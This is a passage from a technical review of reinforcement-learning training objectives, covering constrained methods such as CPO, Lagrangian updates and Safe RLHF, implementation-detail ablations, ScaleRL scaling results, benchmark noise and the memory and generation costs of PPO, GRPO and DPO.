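$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The policy update can be ordinary PPO or TRPO with $\lambda$ times the cost subtracted from the reward. After each batch, the program changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation, and never lets it fall below zero:

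$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

With a threshold of 25, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at zero, three updates might go as follows:

| Batch | Average cost | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.05 × 40 = +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.05 × 20 = +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25 | 2.75 |

After the third batch, the policy meets the limit, but each unit of cost still cancels 2.75 units of reward. The policy may therefore keep reducing its cost long after it needs to. The multiplier can also lag when cost rises. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

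CPO also has a multiplier, but computes it from scratch at each update. In the example with two weights, CPO takes the step that TRPO would take if each unit of cost cancelled 0.042 units of reward.

The usual convergence theorem for Lagrangian methods applies to the average over all the policies in a run, and it assumes a problem structure that neural networks lack. If training alternates between policies with costs of 15 and 35, the average is 25, but the last policy may be the one at 35. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a modified update for language models under which the last policy provably converges.

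### The Safety Gym comparison

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) reversed the earlier ranking of CPO and the Lagrangian method. It contains 18 constrained tasks in which one of three simulated robots reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. Obstacles move to new positions at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and ran each method three times per task. The scores are relative to PPO without a constraint:

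| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO removed less than half of PPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors in CPO's update kept it from satisfying the constraints, and that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They acknowledge that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, which shares an author with theirs.

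Errors may harm CPO more because of how each method sets its multiplier. CPO recalculates its multiplier at each update, so if its linear estimate of the cost is too optimistic, the next update can repeat the mistake. A Lagrangian multiplier accumulates the measured violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is within the limit. The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly. It also left out the learned prediction of danger that had given CPO a margin of safety in 2017, although CPO had nearly met its limits without that prediction.

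The Lagrangian methods gave up a great deal of reward. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier had a normalised return of zero, and TRPO with a multiplier reached 0.05. A robot that hardly attempts its task can easily satisfy a safety limit. Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand and warn that the scores may not represent each method's best performance.

### What a fixed weight can reproduce

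Developers more often choose a weight $w$ in advance and maximise $J - w J_C$. When $w = \lambda$, the Lagrangian differs from this objective only by the constant $\lambda d$. In well-behaved problems, the constrained solution is therefore among the optima of the fixed-weight objective if $w$ equals the final multiplier. The practical benefit of the constraint is that developers do not have to know that weight beforehand.

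Sometimes no fixed weight on the cost can single out the best policy that meets the limit. Suppose a robot can go fast, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or slowly, with a return of 4 and no cost. If the average cost can be at most 25, the best policy goes fast half the time and has an average return of 7. With a weight below 0.12, the optimal policy is always to go fast, and with a weight above 0.12, it is always to go slowly. At exactly 0.12, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the penalised objective doesn't favour going fast half the time.

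Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained the four-legged robot to run in a circle. A penalty weight of 1 produced a policy with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn reward. For a language model, a KL penalty usually smooths out such jumps because the optimal response probabilities then change gradually with the weight. Developers still have to find the right weight by trial and error, and search again if the scale of the reward changes. A fixed weight also doesn't guarantee that the cost stays below a limit during training.

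### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model. Labellers often face a conflict between helpfulness and safety. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer may be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. The researchers asked labellers to rank responses separately on each quality and to mark each response as safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the safety data to train a cost model, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

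The researchers initially wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. The threshold was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which leaves a margin below the boundary between safe and harmful. PPO updated the policy, and the multiplier followed the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, (\bar{C} - d)$$

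where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of the cost. The second round started with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.04$. If the average cost was 2, the violation was 5, and one update would raise $\lambda$ to about 0.55. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53% of the test prompts. After three rounds, the figure was 2.45%, and human judges also rated the model as more helpful. Each round added new preference data, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement did not come from the constraint alone.

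Safe RLHF was also compared with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 judging the responses. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but these were still worse than Safe RLHF's. A fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier should have much the same optimum, so the method's advantage may come from the path training took or from gaps between the tested weights. Testing more weights around 1 and 2 would help separate these explanations.

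The cost model is imperfect. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. The policy can learn to exploit the cost model's errors, just as it can exploit those of a flawed reward model. Because the multiplier is adjusted using the cost model's scores, it cannot correct for these errors.

*Safe RLHF* has several successors. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same scheme to models that also process images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises *Safe RLHF* as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because it trains separate reward and safety models and then adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. Constrained DPO avoids PPO but must repeat DPO as the multiplier changes. SafeDPO (2025) reduces the constrained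 problem to supervised learning.

### Thresholds for several reward models

Constraints can also stop a policy from pursuing a reward beyond the point where doing so is useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue conversations using two rewards, one for resemblance to a human reply and one for matching its intent. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point and use it as the threshold for that reward.

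The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of thresholds differs from the turning points seen when optimising each reward alone. Moskovitz and colleagues found the best pair by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. They also proposed a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run. Both approaches need occasional access to the true evaluation, which in this study was an average of other automatic text measures rather than human judgement.

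One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to reach at least its threshold. This allows one reward to drift past its proxy point while training improves the other. A second version requires each reward to equal its threshold, so a reward's multiplier can become negative and push the reward back down when it is too high. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constrained methods improved evaluation performance.

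How quickly the multipliers adjust matters here too. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a reward model based on a language model. The original passed the multipliers through a smooth function to keep them between −1 and 1, which left them high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. The new version clipped them to that range instead.

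### Constraints in GRPO

GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of a multiplier. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct and one of them breaks a rule. If the program subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and then normalises, the offending answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.5, because its distance from the group mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to $\lambda$.

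*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) normalises the reward and each cost separately, then applies the multipliers. In the example, this makes the advantage −0.26 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and −1.32 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Each cost records whether a response breaks a rule, so a threshold of 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses may break it.

The repair changes the objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing each cost by its own standard deviation gives extra weight to rare violations, just as GRPO's usual division gives extra weight to hard questions. The multiplier still responds to the actual violation rate, so it can enforce the threshold, but the resulting balance between reward and cost may not be the best for the original problem. Girgis and colleagues report better adherence to constraints, with equal or better task performance,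 in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

### Rare but severe violations

An average-cost constraint permits any pattern of violations with a low enough average. In Safety Gym, a robot that spent one episode in 40 entirely inside a danger zone and behaved perfectly in the others would average exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode. The benchmark also assigns every unsafe step a cost of 1, however serious the harm.

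The same applies to Safe RLHF with its threshold of −3. If 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.3 and the policy passes. A lower threshold would reject this policy, but it would also penalise responses that are already harmless.

Other constraints limit high costs directly, rather than the overall average. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set level. The policy above would violate a rule that at most 1% of responses may have a positive cost. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst cases, which is +10 for the worst 5% of this policy's responses. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs.

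Training still has to estimate these quantities from samples. A batch of 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful response that occurs once in a million, and the multiplier cannot adjust for a harm that is missing from the data. Developers can search for these cases deliberately, as Dai and colleagues did with adversarial prompts, but the measured cost then reflects the chosen prompts and not the rate of harm in ordinary use.

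## What controlled comparisons show

A paper that introduces an objective usually changes other parts of the training program as well, so readers cannot tell from a higher score how much the new objective contributed. Controlled comparisons change one part at a time. In the best-known comparison of TRPO and PPO, from 2020, implementation details mattered more than the choice between the two objectives.

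### Nine changes outside PPO's formula

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined OpenAI's standard PPO program. It contained nine changes that the PPO paper omitted or barely mentioned:

| Change | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the value network's predictions move in an update |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
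| Orthogonal initialisation | Sets the starting weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off rewards outside a range, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales the state to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off state values outside a range, usually ±10 |
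| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5 |

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test only four of PPO's implementation details in every combination. They trained PPO on a simulated walker and a humanoid with each of the 16 combinations, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, learning-rate annealing and network initialisation all had large effects, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards.

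They then crossed the two algorithms with the code changes. "Plain" versions have none of PPO's extra changes, and "full" versions have them. Each figure is an average over at least 80 trained policies, with a 95% confidence interval of between 2% and 6% on either side:

| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| Plain PPO | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
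| Full TRPO | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| Full PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Earlier comparisons set full PPO, with its code changes, against plain TRPO. On the walker, full PPO leads by 501 points, but plain PPO trails plain TRPO by 56, so the code changes account for the whole lead. Switching the algorithm contributes 99 points of the 470-point lead on the hopper and 88 of the 220-point lead on the humanoid.

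These shares depend on the order of the switches, because the code changes help the two algorithms by different amounts. On the humanoid, they raise PPO's reward by 20% and TRPO's by 76%, and full TRPO clearly beats full PPO. This contradicts Engstrom and colleagues' claim that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the code is the same. Their broader finding still holds, because the largest effect of the code changes exceeded the largest effect of switching algorithms on every task (557 against 242 on the walker, 421 against 99 on the hopper and 444 against 224 on the humanoid).

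### Clipping, the learning rate and the size of a step

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far PPO's policies moved on the humanoid task. The largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed well below TRPO's limit of 0.07. The divergence rose during training in plain PPO, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both versions use the same clipped objective, so the rest of the code partly determines the size of PPO's steps.

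After its settings were retuned, PPO without clipping scored 2,867 on the walker, 2,371 on the hopper and 831 on the humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that high rewards do not require clipping. The humanoid result supports this conclusion and the hopper result roughly does, but on the walker the score is 13% below full PPO's and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

The best learning rates for the policy were five to seven and a half times smaller without clipping than with it, which suggests that smaller steps took clipping's place. Small steps can partly limit how much the policy changes, so the very poor score of the unlimited surrogate in PPO's original ablation may partly reflect a learning rate that suited clipped updates.

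Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied the same question at large scale in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, which covers methods that learn from the current policy's own data. The settings in both studies are now dated. Engstrom and colleagues' networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and a language model has no joint positions to normalise. But language-model training has its own secondary choices, such as numerical precision, how to average the loss over tokens and which problems to train on.

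### Ceiling and speed in ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing such choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They measured the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted it to a curve:

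$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. An objective can improve the ceiling, the speed or both. ScaleRL's fitted values are 0.61 for $A$, 2,542 for $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 1.92 for $B$, so it reaches 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000.

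The curve predicted longer runs well. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, it closely matched the second half. Three independent runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

They tested each choice in two ways. The first was to add it to a baseline resembling GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The second was to remove it from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000. The results differ:

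| Choice | Added to the baseline | Removed from the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower without it |
| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Dropping groups with identical rewards | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, not the group's | Little difference | Similar ceiling |
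| Updating the generators continuously | Similar ceiling, much faster | Similar ceiling |

CISPO's large advantage over DAPO in the short tests disappeared once the other parts of ScaleRL were in place. One possible reason is numerical precision. Khatri and colleagues found that the 32-bit output layer helps GRPO and DAPO losses far more than the full recipe, so CISPO may have looked better in the baseline partly because it tolerates rounding errors. Qi and colleagues' FP16 experiments, in which the differences between objectives nearly vanished, are consistent with this explanation.

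The remaining difference is speed. With the ceiling held equal, $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute than CISPO to reach 90% of the gain. This figure is uncertain because fits to different stretches of the 100,000-hour run gave values of $B$ from 1.56 to 1.70, and each reversed choice was tested in only one run.

Some choices outside the objective raised the ceiling by more than the margin of error. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, as did increasing the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. Each change also more than quadrupled the compute needed to achieve half of the gain, so a short test would have favoured the smaller batch and the shorter limit. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, reached a ceiling of 0.710.

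The batch-size runs also weaken the common argument that DAPO's higher clipping limit helps because higher entropy during training leads to better results. The runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, but the larger batch produced a model that did much better on outside tests.

CISPO's clearest advantage in these experiments was that it needed little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 on its weights gave nearly the same results. With DAPO's loss, increasing the upper clipping limit first raised the performance ceiling and then lowered it. GSPO performed poorly at its published clipping range but well at one about ten times wider. Several GSPO runs also diverged partway through, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help.

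### Results that depend on the starting model

Most of ScaleRL's comparisons began from a single model that had already trained on worked solutions. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) varied the starting point, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "aligned" version that had received further training. All the runs used the same training framework and PPO's loss without a value network, on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard maths problems.

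DAPO's higher clipping limit helped the aligned models but did little for the base models, or even harmed them. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models, so raising the limit could spare few tokens from clipping. The smaller aligned model kept improving up to the highest limit tested, 1.32, while the larger one did best at 1.28, DAPO's own setting.

The best way of averaging the loss depended on the model. Giving every token equal weight improved the 8-billion-parameter base model, but giving every response equal weight worked better for the aligned version on most datasets. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens and made little difference at 20,000.

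On easy problems, training was more stable when advantages were not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the standard deviation being very small on such problems. If 99% of the answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and dividing by it makes every advantage ten times larger. This explanation may be incomplete, because an optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of a gradual change in the scale of the gradients.

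Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques in a method called Lite PPO. It normalises rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and it gives every token equal weight. Lite PPO beat GRPO and DAPO on the base models, and on the smaller one the other two methods peaked and then collapsed. This is good evidence that DAPO's additional parts are not always necessary, but weaker evidence that Lite PPO is the best choice, because its two parts had been selected on the same models. Liu and colleagues did not test Lite PPO on the aligned models, for which their own results favour a different way of averaging. Reinforcement learning improved those models by only about two points, which leaves little room for one objective to beat another.

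Liu and colleagues found a clear advantage in using the batch's standard deviation, while Khatri and colleagues found almost none. The two studies used different models, data and training lengths, and any of these could explain the different results.

### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on a number puzzle

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Four tests of other skills then measured whether the training had carried over. Scores are percentages:

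| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

All three methods improved on the starting model, and PPO and GRPO scored nearly the same. DAPO's lead on GSM8K is 2.5 points. The test has about 1,300 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is 1.4 points without counting variation between training runs, and Lian reports no repeated runs. DAPO also differs from GRPO in its clipping limits, averaging over tokens and lack of a KL penalty, so the table cannot show which of these differences helped.

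DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, brought no gain in Lian's comparison on Countdown and made each training step over 25% slower. It brought the largest gain in DAPO's own experiments on competition maths. Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and so reinforce mediocre ones, but DAPO's published rule keeps mixed groups whole. The difference in tasks is a simpler explanation, because the rule matters only when many groups are uniform.

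### Why CISPO succeeded in one study and collapsed in another

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* and ScaleRL report conflicting results for CISPO. In the first paper's DPPO experiments, CISPO collapsed in a stability test on a small model and again in one of the larger runs. In ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues trained with CISPO for 100,000 GPU-hours without a collapse.

The rankings themselves are compatible. ScaleRL compared CISPO with DAPO's loss and GSPO, and did not include a method with an explicit divergence limit. The conflict concerns stability, and the conditions differed in several ways that could affect it:

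| Condition | ScaleRL | DPPO's stability test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Precision | 32-bit output layer | BF16, to expose instability |
| Data for each update | 768 responses per gradient step | 512 responses for four gradient steps |
| Age of the data | Up to eight updates | Up to three updates within a batch |
| Problems | About 52,000, each dropped once the model solved it 90% of the time | 1,460 that the model could already sometimes solve |

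The age of the data is an unlikely cause, since ScaleRL allowed older data. Precision is a more likely one, because it changed the results of other objectives so much. The rule for dropping problems could also matter. ScaleRL stops training on problems the model solves almost every time, where a rare wrong answer gets a strongly negative advantage. The DPPO paper traced collapse to a few updates that sharply lowered the probability of tokens in wrong answers.

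None of this fully explains the larger run, in which CISPO collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model without routing replay. The cap on the weights was 5, which is within the range that worked in ScaleRL. Using a mixture-of-experts model isn't enough to cause collapse either, because ScaleRL remained stable on Scout. Running CISPO in the DPPO test with a 32-bit output layer, and then with ScaleRL's rule for dropping problems, would separate two of these explanations and would take little compute.

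### How benchmark comparisons mislead

Many of the comparisons between objectives rest on AIME, which has 30 questions a year. If a model answers half of them correctly with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 13 points if their errors are independent. A standard error of 2 points would require 625 questions. Averaging many attempts per question removes the luck of single attempts, but the result still depends on which 30 questions the examiners chose. Comparing two models question by question helps, because both face the same easy and hard problems.

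Results also vary between training runs. On the walker, the 95% interval for full PPO was about 135 points either side of the average. Since that average covered 80 trained policies, the standard deviation across individual policies must have been roughly 600 points. An average of three runs, the number that the 2017 PPO paper used for each task, would then have a standard error of about 350, which is larger than the 242-point gap between full PPO and full TRPO. Language-model studies seldom have the budget for even three runs. The published configuration of *Tricks or Traps?* lists one random seed, and the shaded bands around its curves show fluctuations within a run, so they don't measure how much the final result would vary between runs.

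Test settings can also outweigh the choice of objective. Lian tested an existing model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, with different limits on answer length. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 52.2% with 2,500 tokens to 73.4% with 16,000. An objective that makes answers longer can therefore look worse than another under a tight limit and better under a generous one. Lian's own comparison of objectives used a limit of 2,048 tokens.

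The choice of model family limits how far the results extend. Lian used one Qwen2.5 model. Liu and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and warn that other families may behave differently. Even within Qwen3, the benefit of a higher clipping limit depended on whether the model was base or aligned.

Unequal tuning is harder to detect from a results table. Khatri and colleagues would have ranked GSPO well below its real performance if they had kept its published clipping range. Researchers also know their own method best and have usually developed it on the models they use for the comparison. ScaleRL beat recipes from DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax, but Khatri and colleagues had chosen its parts on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same validation problems. Tuning can also be unequal when researchers have no method to promote. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination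 of code changes for full TRPO but kept the combination from OpenAI's program for full PPO, so the extra search may explain part of TRPO's lead on the humanoid.

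## Choosing an objective by cost and conditions

Benchmarks rarely show clear differences between the leading objectives, so developers often have to choose based on the resources each one needs and the conditions of the job.

### Memory

A network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the working weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weight. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen.

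Lambert counts four models in memory for PPO with a learned reward and three for GRPO, or two if GRPO runs without a KL penalty. A program that checks answers removes the reward model as well. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Setup | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward and learned cost | Policy, two value networks | Reference, reward, cost | 378 GB |
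| PPO, learned reward | Policy, value network | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| GRPO, learned reward | Policy | Reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO, checking program | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO, checking program, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | Policy | None | 112 GB |

Dropping the value network cuts PPO's total memory by 44%. Dropping the reference model from GRPO with a checking program saves only 11%, but that can still determine whether a run fits. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, explains that its developers trained without a reference model because the policy and the reference together exceeded the memory of two H100 processors. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they would take 126 GB of the 160 GB on a pair of 80 GB cards. The remaining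 34 GB would have to hold the intermediate results of training and the generation software's copy of the weights.

If developers train only small added matrices (LoRA), the policy needs little more than 14 GB. The reference model takes no extra memory, because switching the matrices off recovers it.

### The cost of generating responses

Memory determines whether a run fits on the hardware, but how long it takes often depends more on generation. Producing a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but the model must produce tokens one at a time, and each one requires reading all the weights. On a processor that reads 3 TB per second, reading 14 GB takes about 4.7 milliseconds, so a response of 16,000 tokens takes at least 75 seconds. Many responses can share each reading of the weights, which raises total output but does not make the longest response finish sooner.

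Suppose generation takes 70% of a GRPO training step and the update takes 30%. Halving the computation in the update would shorten the step by 15%, while adding a value network as large as the policy would lengthen it by about 30%. An objective that reached the same score in half the steps would cut training time by 50%, so how much the policy learns from each response usually matters more than how much computation the objective requires. DPO saves the most time because it needs no generation.

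Shortcuts in generation can also change what training optimises. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's later models, describes a cluster that may interrupt any job at any time. Restarting interrupted responses from scratch would favour short ones, since they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 5% per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response finishes 95% of the time and a 10,000-token response 60% of the time. If the model started equal numbers of each, 61% of the completed responses would be short. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from the last saved token.

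### What developers report

Developers that release their models' weights often publish their training objectives too. More recent examples include the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's report.

| Developer | Objective | Limit on each update | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 (2026) | GRPO for separate specialists, then distillation | Clipping, with settings close to earlier models | Distillation avoids the losses common when one run mixes domains |
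| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Policy gradient with the group's mean reward as baseline | Mask on token ratios, plus a penalty on moving from the rollout policy | Differences between training and generation software |
| MiniMax, M1 (2025) | CISPO | Cap on token weights | Clipping silenced rare words that open new lines of thought |
| Alibaba, GSPO (2025) | GSPO | Clipping of whole responses | Token ratios were too noisy |

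Kimi K2.5's mask switches off a token's gradient when the logarithm of its probability ratio $\rho$ leaves a fixed interval, whether the advantage is positive or negative. PPO would still correct a token whose probability had moved in the wrong direction, and without that correction PPO failed on Wang and colleagues' robot tasks. Moonshot's formula also subtracts $\tau(\log \rho)^2$ for each token, where $\tau$ is a fixed coefficient. The mask doesn't apply to this penalty, so the penalty can still pull the ratio back towards the interval, which may be why the simpler mask works here. Moonshot calls the mask essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

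For V4, DeepSeek changed the structure of training more than the objective, replacing V3.2's mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation. It used GRPO to train a specialist for each domain, as well as separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty. The final model then learned to match more than ten specialists on responses it generated itself, by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from them. This avoided the need for a single penalty to suit every domain, which DeepSeek had already noted as a problem with V3.2.

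Other developers often estimate such a divergence from the sampled token alone and use it as the advantage. DeepSeek reports that this makes the gradient noisy and often destabilises training, so it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary. To save memory, its software stores the output of each specialist's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when needed. For tasks that are hard to check, V4 uses the policy itself, rather than a separate reward model, to grade responses against written criteria. This saves memory but requires more generation.

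Developers drop the reference penalty for different reasons. Aryabhata 2's developers dropped it because they lacked the memory for it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it to zero because the model has to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, to protect existing abilities and prevent over-optimisation.

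A KL penalty does not require a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so it had no earlier model to preserve, but its GRPO baseline included a penalty of 0.04 on divergence from the rollout policy. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when reward was rare and came only at the end of a rollout.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the objectives they use to train their closed models. OpenAI's o1 system card, for example, describes large-scale reinforcement learning only in general terms. The published recipes may therefore differ from those used to train the strongest models.

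PPO was familiar in robotics before RLHF made it widely known elsewhere, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It remains a natural default in robotics because simulators supply fresh data easily and the networks are small. A value network with 10,000 parameters needs about 160 kB in training, so replacing it would save almost no memory. Constrained methods suit robots with measurable safety limits, though the Safety Gym comparisons were all run in simulation.

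### The criteria

| Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The developer cannot sample and score new responses | DPO or another preference loss |
| The action space is small | PPO or TRPO, with the divergence computed exactly |
| The action space is a large vocabulary | Limits based on the sampled token or the most likely tokens |
| Responses are long | A group baseline, or a value network with careful initial training |
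| The data are several updates old | A limit measured from the probabilities recorded during generation |
| The policy can exploit the reward | A reference penalty, early stopping or a threshold on the reward |
| A failed run is very expensive | An explicit divergence limit and higher numerical precision |
| Some behaviour must stay below a limit | A cost constraint with an adjustable multiplier |
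| The tuning budget is small | DPO, or a method that works across a wide range of settings |

The choice of objective depends first on whether new responses can be sampled, because most of the options require it. It depends next on whether the policy must meet a hard behavioural limit, because no setting of the clipping range or the reference penalty can enforce one. The remaining conditions mostly affect cost and stability.

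Tuning can use more compute than a better update formula would save. Trying every combination of three values for four settings takes 81 runs. At 4,000 GPU-hours per run, the length of ScaleRL's short tests, the search would take 324,000 GPU-hours, while a method with only two sensitive settings would need 36,000. Few teams search every combination, but a method that tolerates poorly chosen settings, as CISPO did in ScaleRL's tests, is still valuable.

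Good monitoring can justify a less cautious objective, because a team that notices a failure early loses less training time. Suppose a cautious objective makes a run 20% longer than a fast one but lowers the chance of collapse from 25% to 5%. If the team discovers each collapse only at the end and starts again, the fast objective takes on average 1.33 times the length of one fast run, and the cautious objective takes 1.26 times. If the team stops failing runs halfway, the averages are 1.17 for the fast objective and 1.23 for the cautious one.

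### A robot trained in simulation and run on hardware

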